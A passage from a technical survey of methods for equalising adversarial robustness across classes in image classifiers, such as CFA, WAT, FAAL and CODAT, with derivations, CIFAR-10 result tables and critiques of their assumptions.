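Here ℓ̃ⱼ is the loss on training image j under attack, Rᵢ is the average of these losses over class i, R̄ is the mean of the Rᵢ over the L classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For classes of equal size, differentiating with respect to Rᵢ shows that the penalty amounts to a class weight:

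$$w_i=1+2\lambda\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

A class whose loss is above the mean gets a weight above 1, and a class whose loss is below the mean gets a weight below 1. If a class's loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean, its weight is negative, and training pushes its loss up. FRL also reduces the weight of classes within their limits, but by the same amount for each, while the variance penalty reduces it most for the class with the lowest loss.

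The three models used earlier to compare fairness measures show the effect. Their robust errors by class are 30, 50 and 70% for Model A, 50, 50 and 70% for Model B, and 34, 50 and 60% for Model C. The table uses these error rates as the Rᵢ, and a lower objective is better.

| λ | Class weights in Model A | Objective, A | Objective, B | Objective, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.480 |
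| 2.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.567 | 0.589 | 0.509 |
| 5 | −1, 1, 3 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.537 |
| 40 | −15, 1, 17 | 1.567 | 0.922 | 0.939 |

At λ = 5, Model B scores better than Model A, even though the only difference between them is that Model B does worse on one class. At λ = 40, Model B also scores better than Model C. Actual training uses losses rather than error rates, and losses can differ by more than 1 between classes. At λ = 0.5, a class whose loss is 1 below the mean gets a weight of zero.

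Ma and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on the true adversarial risk. The bound is the training risk plus a term that grows with the square root of the variance and shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound applies to the average risk, so it gives no guarantee for the weakest class.

The measured effect is small. For a ResNet18 under PGD-20 at 16/255, the results were:

| Training budget | Variance, PGD training (squared points) | Variance, Fairly Adversarial Training (squared points) | Average robust accuracy, PGD training (%) | Average robust accuracy, Fairly Adversarial Training (%) |
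|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 10 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 8/255 | 50 | 46 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 12/255 | 98 | 84 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| 16/255 | 128 | 106 | 22.5 | 22.8 |

The last row corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from 11.3 to 10.3 points. The average rose slightly in three of the four rows, so some classes in those networks must have improved, rather than the best ones merely getting worse. The variance does not show whether cats were among those that improved. The figures also have no error bars, which matters for differences this small.

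### Evidence that classes need different settings

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, studied how the training budget affects each class's robustness at the usual test budget of 8/255. They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. For each class, they averaged robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack over epochs 101 to 120, when robustness peaks, and separately over the last 20 of the 200 epochs.

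At peak robustness, the easy classes became steadily more robust as the budget grew to 16/255. The hard classes, especially birds, cats and deer, became less robust once the budget passed 8/255. In the last twenty epochs, larger budgets helped every class. Wei and colleagues infer that a large budget mainly reduces robust overfitting in hard classes and does not raise the best robustness those classes can reach.

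Varying β in TRADES from 1 to 8 produced a similar split. Easy classes gained robustness and lost little clean accuracy, while hard classes gained little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

They explain the difference with a model in which each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones. The reliable feature matches the label with probability p₊ in the easy class and a lower probability p₋ in the hard class. The weak features lean towards the label by a small amount η, which an attack can cancel. The classifier gives the reliable feature a weight w relative to each weak one. Training with budget ε makes the best weight

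$$w=\frac{1}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}\ln\frac{p_++p_-}{2-p_+-p_-}$$

whereas the clean accuracy of a class with probability p is highest at w = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2η). With p₊ = 0.85, p₋ = 0.70 and η = 0.4, the best value is 2.17 for the easy class and 1.06 for the hard one. Ordinary training gives 1.55, and a budget of 0.2 gives 3.09. Stronger attacks therefore push w past the best point for both classes, but much further past it for the hard class, whose reliable feature is wrong more often.

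The model explains the lost clean accuracy but does not predict the fall beyond 8/255, because the hard class's robust accuracy rises with w in the model, only more slowly than the easy class's. Its classifier also has no constant term, so it cannot shift the boundary towards one class as the Gaussian model does.

### How CFA sets each class's budget and β

CFA takes the robust accuracy tₖ that class k reached on the training data in the previous epoch, a number between 0 and 1, and sets

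$$\epsilon_k=(\lambda_1+t_k)\,\epsilon,\qquad \beta_k=(\lambda_2+t_k)\,\beta$$

where ε and β are the usual settings, 8/255 and 6. Wei and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.5 for PGD training, λ₁ = 0.3 for TRADES, whose training accuracy is higher, and λ₂ = 0.5. With λ₁ = 0.5, a class at 30% trains with a budget of 6.4/255 and a class at 70% with 9.6/255. The loop corrects itself, because a smaller budget makes the training attacks easier to withstand, which raises tₖ and with it the next budget. In the published run, birds, cats, deer and dogs trained below 8/255 and the easy classes above it.

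For TRADES, the loss of an image with label y becomes

$$\frac{\ell\big(h_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta_y\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_y}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x')\big)}{1+\beta_y}$$

The denominator keeps a class with a high β from dominating training. For the class at 30%, β is 4.8 and the clean loss has 17% of the weight. For the class at 70%, β is 7.2 and the clean loss has 12%. A hard class therefore trains more on its clean pictures. (The printed algorithm multiplies by ε where it should multiply by β, evidently a slip.)

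### Skipping checkpoints with a weak worst class

CFA's third part deals with fluctuation in the worst class's robust accuracy. Between epochs 101 and 120 of ordinary adversarial training, this accuracy often changed by nearly ten points from one epoch to the next, while the average across classes moved by less than one. The average peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. Choosing the checkpoint with the best average may therefore yield an unusually unfair model.

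A common way to smooth training is to keep a running average of the weights, θ̄ ← 0.85 θ̄ + 0.15 θ, and use θ̄ as the final network. CFA leaves an epoch out of this average if the worst class falls below 20% robust accuracy on held-out data. Wei and colleagues held out 2% of the training images, or 100 per class. With 100 images, the sampling error near 20% is about four points, so an epoch with a true worst-class accuracy of 24% would be left out roughly one time in six. Skipping a good epoch does little harm, though, because the average still includes the epochs around it.

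### Results under AutoAttack

The results below are accuracies in per cent for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy. "Averaging" means the ordinary running average, with no epochs left out.

| Method | Clean, average (best) | Clean, worst class (best) | Robust, average (best) | Robust, worst class (best) | Robust, average (last) | Robust, worst class (last) |
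|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.3 | 63.9 | 46.7 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 15.5 |
| PGD training, averaging | 81.9 | 61.6 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 44.3 | 18.1 |
| PGD training, CFA | 80.8 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 24.4 | 47.7 | 20.5 |
| TRADES | 82.3 | 67.8 | 48.3 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 18.5 |
| TRADES, averaging | 81.2 | 65.0 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| TRADES, CFA | 80.4 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 26.5 | 49.3 | 21.5 |
| FRL | 82.8 | 71.4 | 45.9 | 25.4 | 44.7 | 23.1 |
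| FRL, averaging | 83.6 | 69.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 | 44.9 | 24.5 |

CFA improves both the average and the worst class over each baseline, which FRL does not manage here. The gain costs about two points of average clean accuracy with TRADES and 1.5 with PGD training. It also involves little levelling down. Compared with TRADES and ordinary averaging, CFA makes birds, cats, deer and frogs clearly more robust and horses and ships slightly less so. (The paper gives the variance across classes as 0.15 with CFA and 0.17 without. Numbers that large can only be standard deviations, of 15 and 17 points.)

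The ablation separates the three parts. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint.

| Parts in use | PGD training, average | PGD training, worst class | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 20.1 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| Class budgets | 47.6 | 22.8 | 48.4 | 22.5 |
| Class β | – | – | 48.9 | 23.5 |
| Class budgets and β | – | – | 49.2 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary averaging | 49.6 | 21.3 | 49.7 | 24.2 |
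| Averaging that skips unfair epochs | 49.3 | 23.1 | 49.4 | 25.1 |
| Full CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 | 50.1 | 26.5 |

With TRADES, much of the benefit comes from ordinary averaging, which doesn't depend on class. It raises worst-class accuracy by 2.5 points, more than class-specific budgets and β do together (2.1). Leaving unfair epochs out of the average adds another 0.9 points, and the class-specific settings then add 1.4. Class-specific budgets alone add only 0.8 points, and the baseline's standard deviation across runs is 0.5. They help more in PGD training, adding 2.7 points without any averaging.

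Wei and colleagues also tested Friendly Adversarial Training, which adjusts the strength of the attack for each image. Its worst class reached only 17.2%, lower than with plain PGD training, and they concluded that adapting to individual examples does not help fairness. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single method, which was designed to improve average robustness. A more direct test is the method in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023), which discards easy adversarial examples and weights the hard ones.

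An unrefereed, undated student re-run is less favourable to CFA. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn trained a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with PGD-20. Adding CFA to TRADES raised average robust accuracy from 19.6% to 20.8%, but the standard deviation across classes grew from 16.4 to 17.6 points. Adding it to PGD training narrowed the spread from 17.5 to 16.1 points but lowered the average from 22.3% to 17.9%. FRL narrowed the spread most, to 13.9 points, with an average of 15.9%. The worst class scored 0% in every network except FRL's, where it scored 1%, or one of the class's 100 test images.

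Ahn also found a class on which CFA's formulas could go wrong. A network trained with PGD at 1/255 reached more than 80% robust accuracy on the training pictures of foxes and 0% on the test pictures. Part of that gap arises because the test attack was eight times as large. Still, CFA treats classes with high training accuracy as easy, so it would give a larger budget to a class that the network has merely memorised.

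### Should hard classes have larger or smaller budgets?

A larger budget is meant to push the decision boundary away from the class that receives it. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds that the shift comes from the difference between the budgets of neighbouring classes, so a hard class needs a larger budget than the classes it resembles.

Wei and colleagues argue for smaller perturbation budgets for hard classes, because these classes lose clean accuracy when trained on strong attacks and gain little robustness. Sun and colleagues' Balance Adversarial Training also uses weaker perturbations for classes that are easy to attack and stronger ones for the rest.

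The two groups disagree partly because they varied different things. Wei and colleagues raised the budget of all ten classes at once, while Xu and colleagues, in their deer experiment, raised only the budget of deer. Both results fit the Gaussian model, in which the boundary moves towards the hard class when both classes' budgets grow and away from it when only the hard class's budget grows.

However, the same model wrongly predicts the effect of CFA's schedule. In the two-dimensional example used for FRL, lowering the hard class's training budget from 0.5 to 0.4 and raising the easy class's to 0.6 increases the hard class's robust error from 4.7% to 5.7%. In real networks, CFA's class budgets made the worst class more robust, and the gain was clear in PGD training. One possible reason for the difference is that a deep network can fail to fit a hard class under strong attack and learn little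 from it, which cannot happen with a straight boundary between two Gaussian clouds.

The AutoAttack scores do not settle the matter either, because the ranking on the worst class depends on the checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, TRADES with CFA leads FRL with averaging by 0.9 points on the worst class and 4.0 on average. At the last checkpoint, FRL leads by 3.0 points on the worst class but trails by 4.4 on average. FRL's worst-class score falls by only 1.1 points between the two checkpoints, compared with 5.0 for CFA, which supports the view that larger budgets reduce overfitting. But at the best checkpoint, FRL also scores 1.4 points higher on the worst class than TRADES with averaging, so reduced overfitting is unlikely to fully explain FRL's worst-class robustness.

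None of these scores isolates the effect of the budgets, since FRL also changes loss weights, and CFA also changes β and averages model weights. Hardy's small replication found no benefit from Remargin for the weakest classes. A cleaner test would repeat the deer experiment for each class, holding the other nine budgets fixed, and report results for every class at both checkpoints.

### Budgets for rare classes

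The argument for larger budgets is stronger when a class is weak because it has few training images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, derive class budgets for such long-tailed data, in which a few classes supply most of the images. Their model has two equally spread Gaussian classes, one of them r times as common as the other. Frequency pushes the boundary towards the rare class, and the budgets cancel this exactly when

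$$(A-\epsilon_{\text{common}})^2-(A-\epsilon_{\text{rare}})^2=\frac{2\sigma^2\ln r}{\|w\|_1^2}$$

Here A is the average distance of a class centre from zero, weighted by how much the classifier uses each feature, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the classifier's weights. The same logarithm produces the gap in Ma and colleagues' equal-spread case. In the example given there, one class is three times as common as the other. If the common class has a budget of 0.5, the rare class needs a budget of 0.93 for both to have the same robust error, which is then 1.7% instead of 0.9% and 3.1%.

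From this, Zhang and colleagues build a rule for any number of classes, called RobustLT:

$$\epsilon_y=\epsilon\left[(1-a)+a\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln r_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\ln r_{y'}}}\right]$$

where r_y is the frequency of the most common class divided by that of class y, P(y′) is the share of training images in class y′, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how unequal the budgets are. The average budget over all training images stays at ε. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 50 times as many images as its rarest, with a = 0.3, the budgets run from 5.6/255 for the most common class to 12.9/255 for the rarest. Training also starts with no perturbation and grows to these budgets gradually, over the first 80% of the run in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

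The theory supports the square root only loosely, because it comes from an upper bound on the difference between the two budgets. In the example, the bound is 1.05 but the actual difference is 0.43. When the imbalance is mild, the difference grows with ln r rather than its square root. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is not universal.

RobustLT raised AutoAttack accuracy when added to each of six training methods on this version of CIFAR-10, using a large wide residual network. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points, and plain PGD training went from 26.2% to 27.5%. Under PGD-20, the eight rarest classes gained 7.4 points with the best of the six methods, from 28.6% to 36.0%. With the same method on a ResNet-18, they gained only 1.0 point, from 31.5% to 32.5%. These scores combine the effects of the class budgets and the gradual start.

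The results support larger budgets for rare classes, which are not necessarily hard. Zhang and colleagues removed progressively more examples from each class in CIFAR-10's standard order, so airplanes are the most common class and ships and trucks are the rarest. Ships and trucks are among the easiest classes when the data are balanced. With balanced data, ln r is zero for every class, so the derivation gives no reason to treat cats and trucks differently.

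## Class weights learned to favour the worst class

Someone has to choose good values for the thresholds in FRL, the penalty strength in Fairly Adversarial Training and the offsets in CFA. Li and Liu (2023) show in *WAT* how sensitive results can be to such a choice. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, using class weights that add up to 1, and varied the weight of the weakest class. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and reduced the average by only 0.09%. Raising it to 0.25 lowered both, presumably because another class had become the weakest.

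Several methods published since 2023 learn the weights during training instead. They treat training as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the class weights that make the loss as high as possible, and the network learns to keep the loss low anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \sum_{k=1}^{C}w_k\,L_k(\theta),\qquad L_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

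Here Lₖ is the average loss under attack on the nₖ training images of class k. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the set 𝒲 limits which weights the opponent may pick. If 𝒲 contains only equal weights, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it contains every possible set of weights, the opponent puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss, and the network minimises the worst-class loss. For three classes with losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, the objective is 0.73 with equal weights and 1.2 when the opponent can pick any weights.

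Training on one class at a time would be unstable, because the network would get worse at the others. Practical methods therefore either change the weights gradually or limit how far they can move from equal weighting. FRL's multipliers also grow while a class does badly, but only when it does worse than a preset threshold.

### Weights that build up over training

Worst-class Adversarial Training (WAT), Li and Liu's method, takes the first route. It uses Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 for choosing repeatedly among options when nobody knows which will turn out best. After each epoch, WAT measures the loss of every class on held-out validation images and sets

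$$w_k^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_s)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}L_j^{\text{val}}(\theta_s)\big)}$$

where η is the learning rate of the weights. With η = 1 and equal starting weights, losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 give weights of about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50. If the losses are the same in the next epoch, the weights become 0.13, 0.20 and 0.67.

Under Hedge, the ratio of two classes' weights depends only on the difference between their total past losses. A class that had higher losses than the others for the first 50 epochs therefore keeps extra weight until its later losses are lower than theirs by the same total amount.

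WAT also gives the average loss its own weight, as if it were an extra class. In the example, the average loss of 0.73 receives a weight of 0.24, which is split equally among the three classes. Their effective weights after the first epoch are 0.25, 0.29 and 0.46, closer to equal than they would be without this extra weight.

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, solve the same problem without a pass over validation images. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), draws a class at random from a learned distribution and then draws a training image from that class. It divides the image's loss by the probability of drawing its class, which makes the estimate correct on average, and uses the result in a Hedge update. By default, half the probability is always spread evenly, so with ten classes each gets between 5% and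 55% of the draws. (The printed update subtracts the loss, which would favour easy classes. This is evidently a slip, because the plotted distribution favours the hard ones.)

### Weights solved afresh in each batch

The second route is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. In this setting the distribution is simply the set of class weights, and the observed one is uniform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, use it in a method called FAAL, which handles each batch in three phases:

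1. PGD generates an adversarial example from every image in the batch.
2. For each class, FAAL computes an average margin mₖ, the highest probability given to a wrong class minus the probability given to the true one. A convex solver then finds the weights that maximise Σ wₖmₖ within a limited distance of equal weights.
3. The network's weights are updated on the cross-entropy loss, with each image's loss multiplied by C times the weight of its class.

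The distance in the second phase is a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,w)=\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\ln\frac{1}{C\,w_k}\le\tau$$

The radius τ limits how unequal the weights can be. At τ = 0 they are all equal and FAAL reduces to ordinary adversarial training. For the three losses above, a radius of 0.05 gives weights of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49, while a radius of 0.5 gives 0.09, 0.12 and 0.79. No weight can reach zero, because the divergence would then be infinite. With ten classes and a radius of 0.5, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, one class can receive at most about 57% of the weight.

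FAAL uses margins in the second phase because they lie between −1 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified images could dominate a class's average. Margins also gave better robust fairness in tests in the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024).

Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), which Shah and colleagues call CODA, replaces the solver with a formula. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, measure the distance from equal weights by the χ² divergence and require

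$$C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(w_k-\frac1C\Big)^2\le\rho$$

They derive the solution with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. Write each weight as wₖ = (1 + uₖ)/C. The uₖ then add up to zero, and the average of their squares is at most ρ. The weighted loss becomes

$$\sum_k w_kL_k=\bar L+\frac1C\sum_k u_k\,(L_k-\bar L)$$

where L̄ is the mean of the class losses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most √(ρV), where V is the variance of the class losses. It reaches this value when each uₖ is proportional to Lₖ − L̄. The opponent's best weights and the resulting loss are therefore

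$$w_k^*=\frac1C\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,(L_k-\bar L)\right],\qquad \max_w\sum_k w_kL_k=\bar L+\sqrt{\rho V}$$

Training can minimise the second expression directly. With ρ = 0.3, the three example losses have weights of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.58, and the objective is 0.92. CODAT thus closely resembles Fairly Adversarial Training, but it penalises the standard deviation of the class losses rather than their variance.

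That difference matters when the classes are nearly equal, because a variance penalty then has almost no effect, whereas FAAL and CODAT still use their full radius. For losses of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, CODAT's weights at ρ = 0.3 are 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. One Hedge step with η = 1 would give 0.330, 0.333 and 0.337. A batch of 128 images has about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class, so some of the differences that affect the weights in FAAL and CODAT are due to chance. On CIFAR-100, a random batch of that size has no images from a given class 28% of the time. FAAL sets the margin of an absent class to −1, as if the network were perfectly robust on it.

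### What the guarantees assume

Hedge guarantees that the opponent does nearly as well as if it had known the best fixed choice from the start. From this, Li and Liu derive a bound on the validation losses over T epochs:

$$\max_k\min_t L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{C}w_k^tL_k^{\text{val}}(\theta_t)+\frac{\ln(C+1)}{\eta T}$$

where k = 0 stands for the average loss. With ten classes, η = 0.1 and 100 epochs, the last term is 0.24.

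The left side uses the best epoch for each class separately, so the bound does not apply to any single network. Suppose two classes have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 after one epoch and 0.8 and 0.2 after the next. The left side is 0.2, even though both networks have a worst-class loss of 0.8.

The right side of the bound is small only if training kept the network's loss low while the class weights kept changing. Gradient descent can guarantee this for convex problems, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The bound also assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the TRADES loss has no upper limit, and a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

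The same paper also bounds the gap between training and test loss, which is a separate problem for class weights. The bound's sample-size term is √C times larger for the worst class than for the average, because each class has only a fraction of the data. The bound holds for every classifier in the family, however it was trained, so it gives no reason to prefer WAT, although Li and Liu present it as an advantage of optimising the worst class.

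CFOL's guarantee avoids two of these problems. It counts errors, which are bounded, and it covers the average error of a random set of saved networks, using the same set for every class. But the bound includes the term 6M/T, where M is the largest number of errors the network can make in T training steps, whatever the order of the classes. If the network gets more than a sixth of the attacked images wrong during training, this term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Pethick and colleagues report an average robust error of almost one half on CIFAR-10. They also report that a single network is enough in practice, but this is an empirical finding.

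FAAL's theorem concerns a different risk, an unknown shift in class proportions. Under the theorem, the weighted loss exceeds the loss after the shift with probability at least 1 − exp(−τn + O(n)), where n is the sample size. As printed, the O(n) term could cancel τn. Zhang and colleagues assume that adversarial perturbations cause such a shift, but an attack changes images without changing their labels, so cats still make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set after an attack.

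FAAL's improvement in worst-class robustness to attacks did not carry over to every kind of ordinary image corruption. Compared with TRADES, FAAL raised worst-class accuracy from 57.3% to 62.4% under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 60.3% to 52.3% under motion blur.

CODAT requires class weights to be non-negative, but its derivation never enforces this. The formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1/√ρ standard deviations below the mean. That limit is 1.83 standard deviations at ρ = 0.3, the setting for ResNet-18, and 1.12 at ρ = 0.8, the setting for a larger network. In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, the automobile class's robust error is 1.35 standard deviations below the mean. If the losses followed the same pattern, the class's weight at ρ = 0.8 would be −0.02. The variance penalty can also produce negative weights.

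As Zhi and colleagues increased ρ from 0.1 to 2, worst-class robust accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to an overly cautious model, but negative weights could also have contributed.

### Training from scratch

WAT's gains have held up better than FRL's when tested by other groups. In Li and Liu's own ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 21.7% with TRADES to 30.1% with WAT, while average accuracy fell from 48.6% to 46.0%. Two other groups later measured worst-class accuracies of 30.7% and 30.9% for WAT on similar networks. When Li and Liu reran Benz and colleagues' reweighting, it reached 29.2% on the worst class, but its average was only 40.3%.

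The learning rate of the class weights, η, sets the trade-off between worst-class and average performance. Raising η from 0.05 to 0.1 gained 2.0 points on the worst class and lost 1.0 on average. Raising it further to 0.5 gained only 1.0 point on the worst class and lost another 2.1 on average.

Zhang and colleagues compared WAT and FAAL on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained for 200 epochs. FAAL started to change the class weights only after epoch 100. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

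| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.7 | 55.8 | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 82.5 | 66.1 | 49.1 | 20.7 |
| TRADES, CFA | 80.4 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 26.5 |
| WAT | 80.4 | 66.0 | 46.2 | 30.7 |
| PGD training, FAAL | 82.2 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| TRADES, FAAL | 81.6 | 68.9 | 48.5 | 33.6 |

FAAL appears to improve the worst class with almost no loss in the average, partly because it also keeps a running average of the network's weights. Weight averaging alone improved TRADES on both measures in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The PGD baseline is also unusually weak here. Wei and colleagues measured 20.1% for its worst class on the same architecture, at a checkpoint chosen partly for worst-class accuracy. FAAL's lead over WAT on the worst class is 2.9 points.

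Zhi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and tested two networks, again with AutoAttack at 8/255. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean average | ResNet-18, robust average | ResNet-18, robust worst class | WRN-34-10, robust average | WRN-34-10, robust worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8 | 47.0 | 18.8 | 47.5 | 22.3 |
| TRADES | 82.4 | 49.5 | 24.5 | 52.2 | 27.7 |
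| FRL, both | 83.5 | 46.1 | 26.4 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| CFOL | 81.4 | 43.0 | 22.1 | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| WAT | 80.1 | 46.8 | 30.9 | 50.1 | 30.3 |
| CODAT | 80.6 | 46.6 | 32.3 | 50.2 | 33.4 |

CODAT leads WAT by 1.4 points on the ResNet-18, but with 1,000 test images per class, the sampling error of a single worst-class score is already about 1.5 points, and variation between training runs adds more. Over three runs of CFOL, worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The lead of 3.1 points on the larger network is better evidence, and so is the result on SVHN, where CODAT reached 38.6% on the worst class and WAT 33.3%. The tables do not include FAAL, so they cannot show which of the two batch methods is better.

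All three methods make the stronger classes somewhat less robust. Compared with TRADES, average robust accuracy on the nine classes other than each network's weakest is 3.8 points lower for WAT in its own paper, 4.1 points lower for CODAT on the ResNet-18, and 2.1 points lower for FAAL applied to TRADES.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class barely changes. Under AutoAttack, CODAT correctly classifies 2 of that class's 100 test images, while PGD training, TRADES and WAT each classify 1 correctly. In FAAL's paper, both FAAL and WAT reach 3.

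Two proposed scores make such changes look large. Li and Liu's score is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. Zhi and colleagues' "fairness elasticity coefficient" is the exponential of the same quantity, so it always ranks methods in the same order. Going from one correct image to two doubles worst-class accuracy. CFOL therefore gets a coefficient of 2.55 on CIFAR-100 for one extra correct image and a lower average, while CODAT gets 2.03 on CIFAR-10 for a gain of 13.5 points over PGD training.

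### Fine-tuning and computing time

The strongest practical argument for FAAL is speed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 with each method. The scores are again percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Fine-tuning method | Epochs | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.1 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
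| FRL, both, 5-point thresholds | 80 | 83.3 | 47.0 | 33.1 |
| FRL, both, 7-point thresholds | 80 | 85.1 | 49.6 | 31.7 |
| CFA | 2 | 86.3 | 50.6 | 24.7 |
| WAT | 2 | 85.3 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| FAAL | 2 | 86.2 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| FAAL with weight perturbation | 2 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 36.9 |

The last row adds a technique that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. It recovers the average robust accuracy that FAAL alone loses. When the starting network was trained with TRADES, FRL and FAAL performed almost equally on the worst class, at 35.4% and 35.3%, though FRL still needed 40 times as many epochs.

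Two epochs are too few to test WAT fairly, because its weights start equal and change slowly. At its usual learning rate of 0.1, a class whose loss is 1 higher than another's has only 1.1 times the other's weight after the first epoch, while FAAL can fully reweight the classes in the first batch. Training FAAL for longer did not clearly help, with worst-class accuracy between 34.0% and 35.8% after two to eight epochs.

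Training a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for one epoch with a single graphics card took 2.63 minutes with TRADES, 2.69 with FAAL, 2.73 with FRL and 2.88 with WAT. At those speeds, fine-tuning takes about five minutes with FAAL and more than three and a half hours with FRL. WAT probably takes longer per epoch because it has to attack the validation images each time. CODAT needs neither validation images nor a solver, but Zhi and colleagues give no timings.

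*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports higher average and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than either FRL or fine-tuning with FAAL.

### What one weight per class cannot express

A class weight cannot change the balance between easy and hard pictures of the same class, however well an algorithm chooses it. It also applies equally to cats mistaken for dogs and cats mistaken for frogs. WAT applies the weight to the whole TRADES loss, so the clean and robust terms rise together, whereas FRL can weight them separately.

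Learned weights narrow the gap between strong and weak classes but do not close it. Zhi and colleagues plotted the distribution of robust accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes under AutoAttack. With PGD training, the classes form two clusters, near 23% and 60%. CODAT brings the clusters closest together but does not merge them.

Letting the opponent weight individual images instead of classes does not always work better. Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with focused online learning, an earlier method based on the same kind of game but with a weight for each training example. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, worst-class robust accuracy was 23.5% with PGD training, 23.7% with example weights and 32.0% with CFOL's class weights. Average robust accuracy, in the same order, was 51.4%, 51.1% and 50.1%.

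One likely reason is that CFOL learns only ten weights, each from thousands of images, while the example-level method learns one for every training image and samples each image only occasionally. The example-level method also favours the images with the highest loss, whether or not they belong to a weak class. The result is evidence against this way of weighting examples, but others could do better.

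## Methods that use which classes are confused with which

A confusion matrix shows how often a network predicts each class for examples of each true class. WAT, FAAL and CODAT use only how badly the network does on each class, while other methods use the rest of the matrix. Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) discourages attacks from pushing examples towards particular classes, DAFA moves weight to a hard class mainly from similar classes, and FAIR-TAT aims its training attacks at the classes the network most often predicts by mistake.

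### Similar classes and the weakest class

Sun and colleagues, who proposed BAT, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different sets of classes and attacked it with PGD. With all ten classes, the worst-class robust error was 81.2%. It fell to 49.3% when they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs, but only to 80.5% when they removed automobiles, frogs, ships and trucks, even though a six-class problem should be easier than a ten-class one.

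Removing four easy classes improved the weakest class by less than a point, which suggests that lowering the weight on ships and trucks does little to help it. WAT and CODAT improve the weakest class by several points, but presumably because they also raise the weight on cats relative to dogs and deer.

In the DAFA paper, Lee and colleagues trained two TRADES networks on the same cat pictures, one with four other animal classes and the other with four vehicle classes. Cats were the least robust class among the animals and the most robust among the vehicles.

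They also extended the model of two Gaussian classes by varying the distance between the centres. Let D be half that distance in each coordinate, minus the perturbation budget. If the easy class has a standard deviation of 1 and the hard class one of K, the robust error of the hard class is

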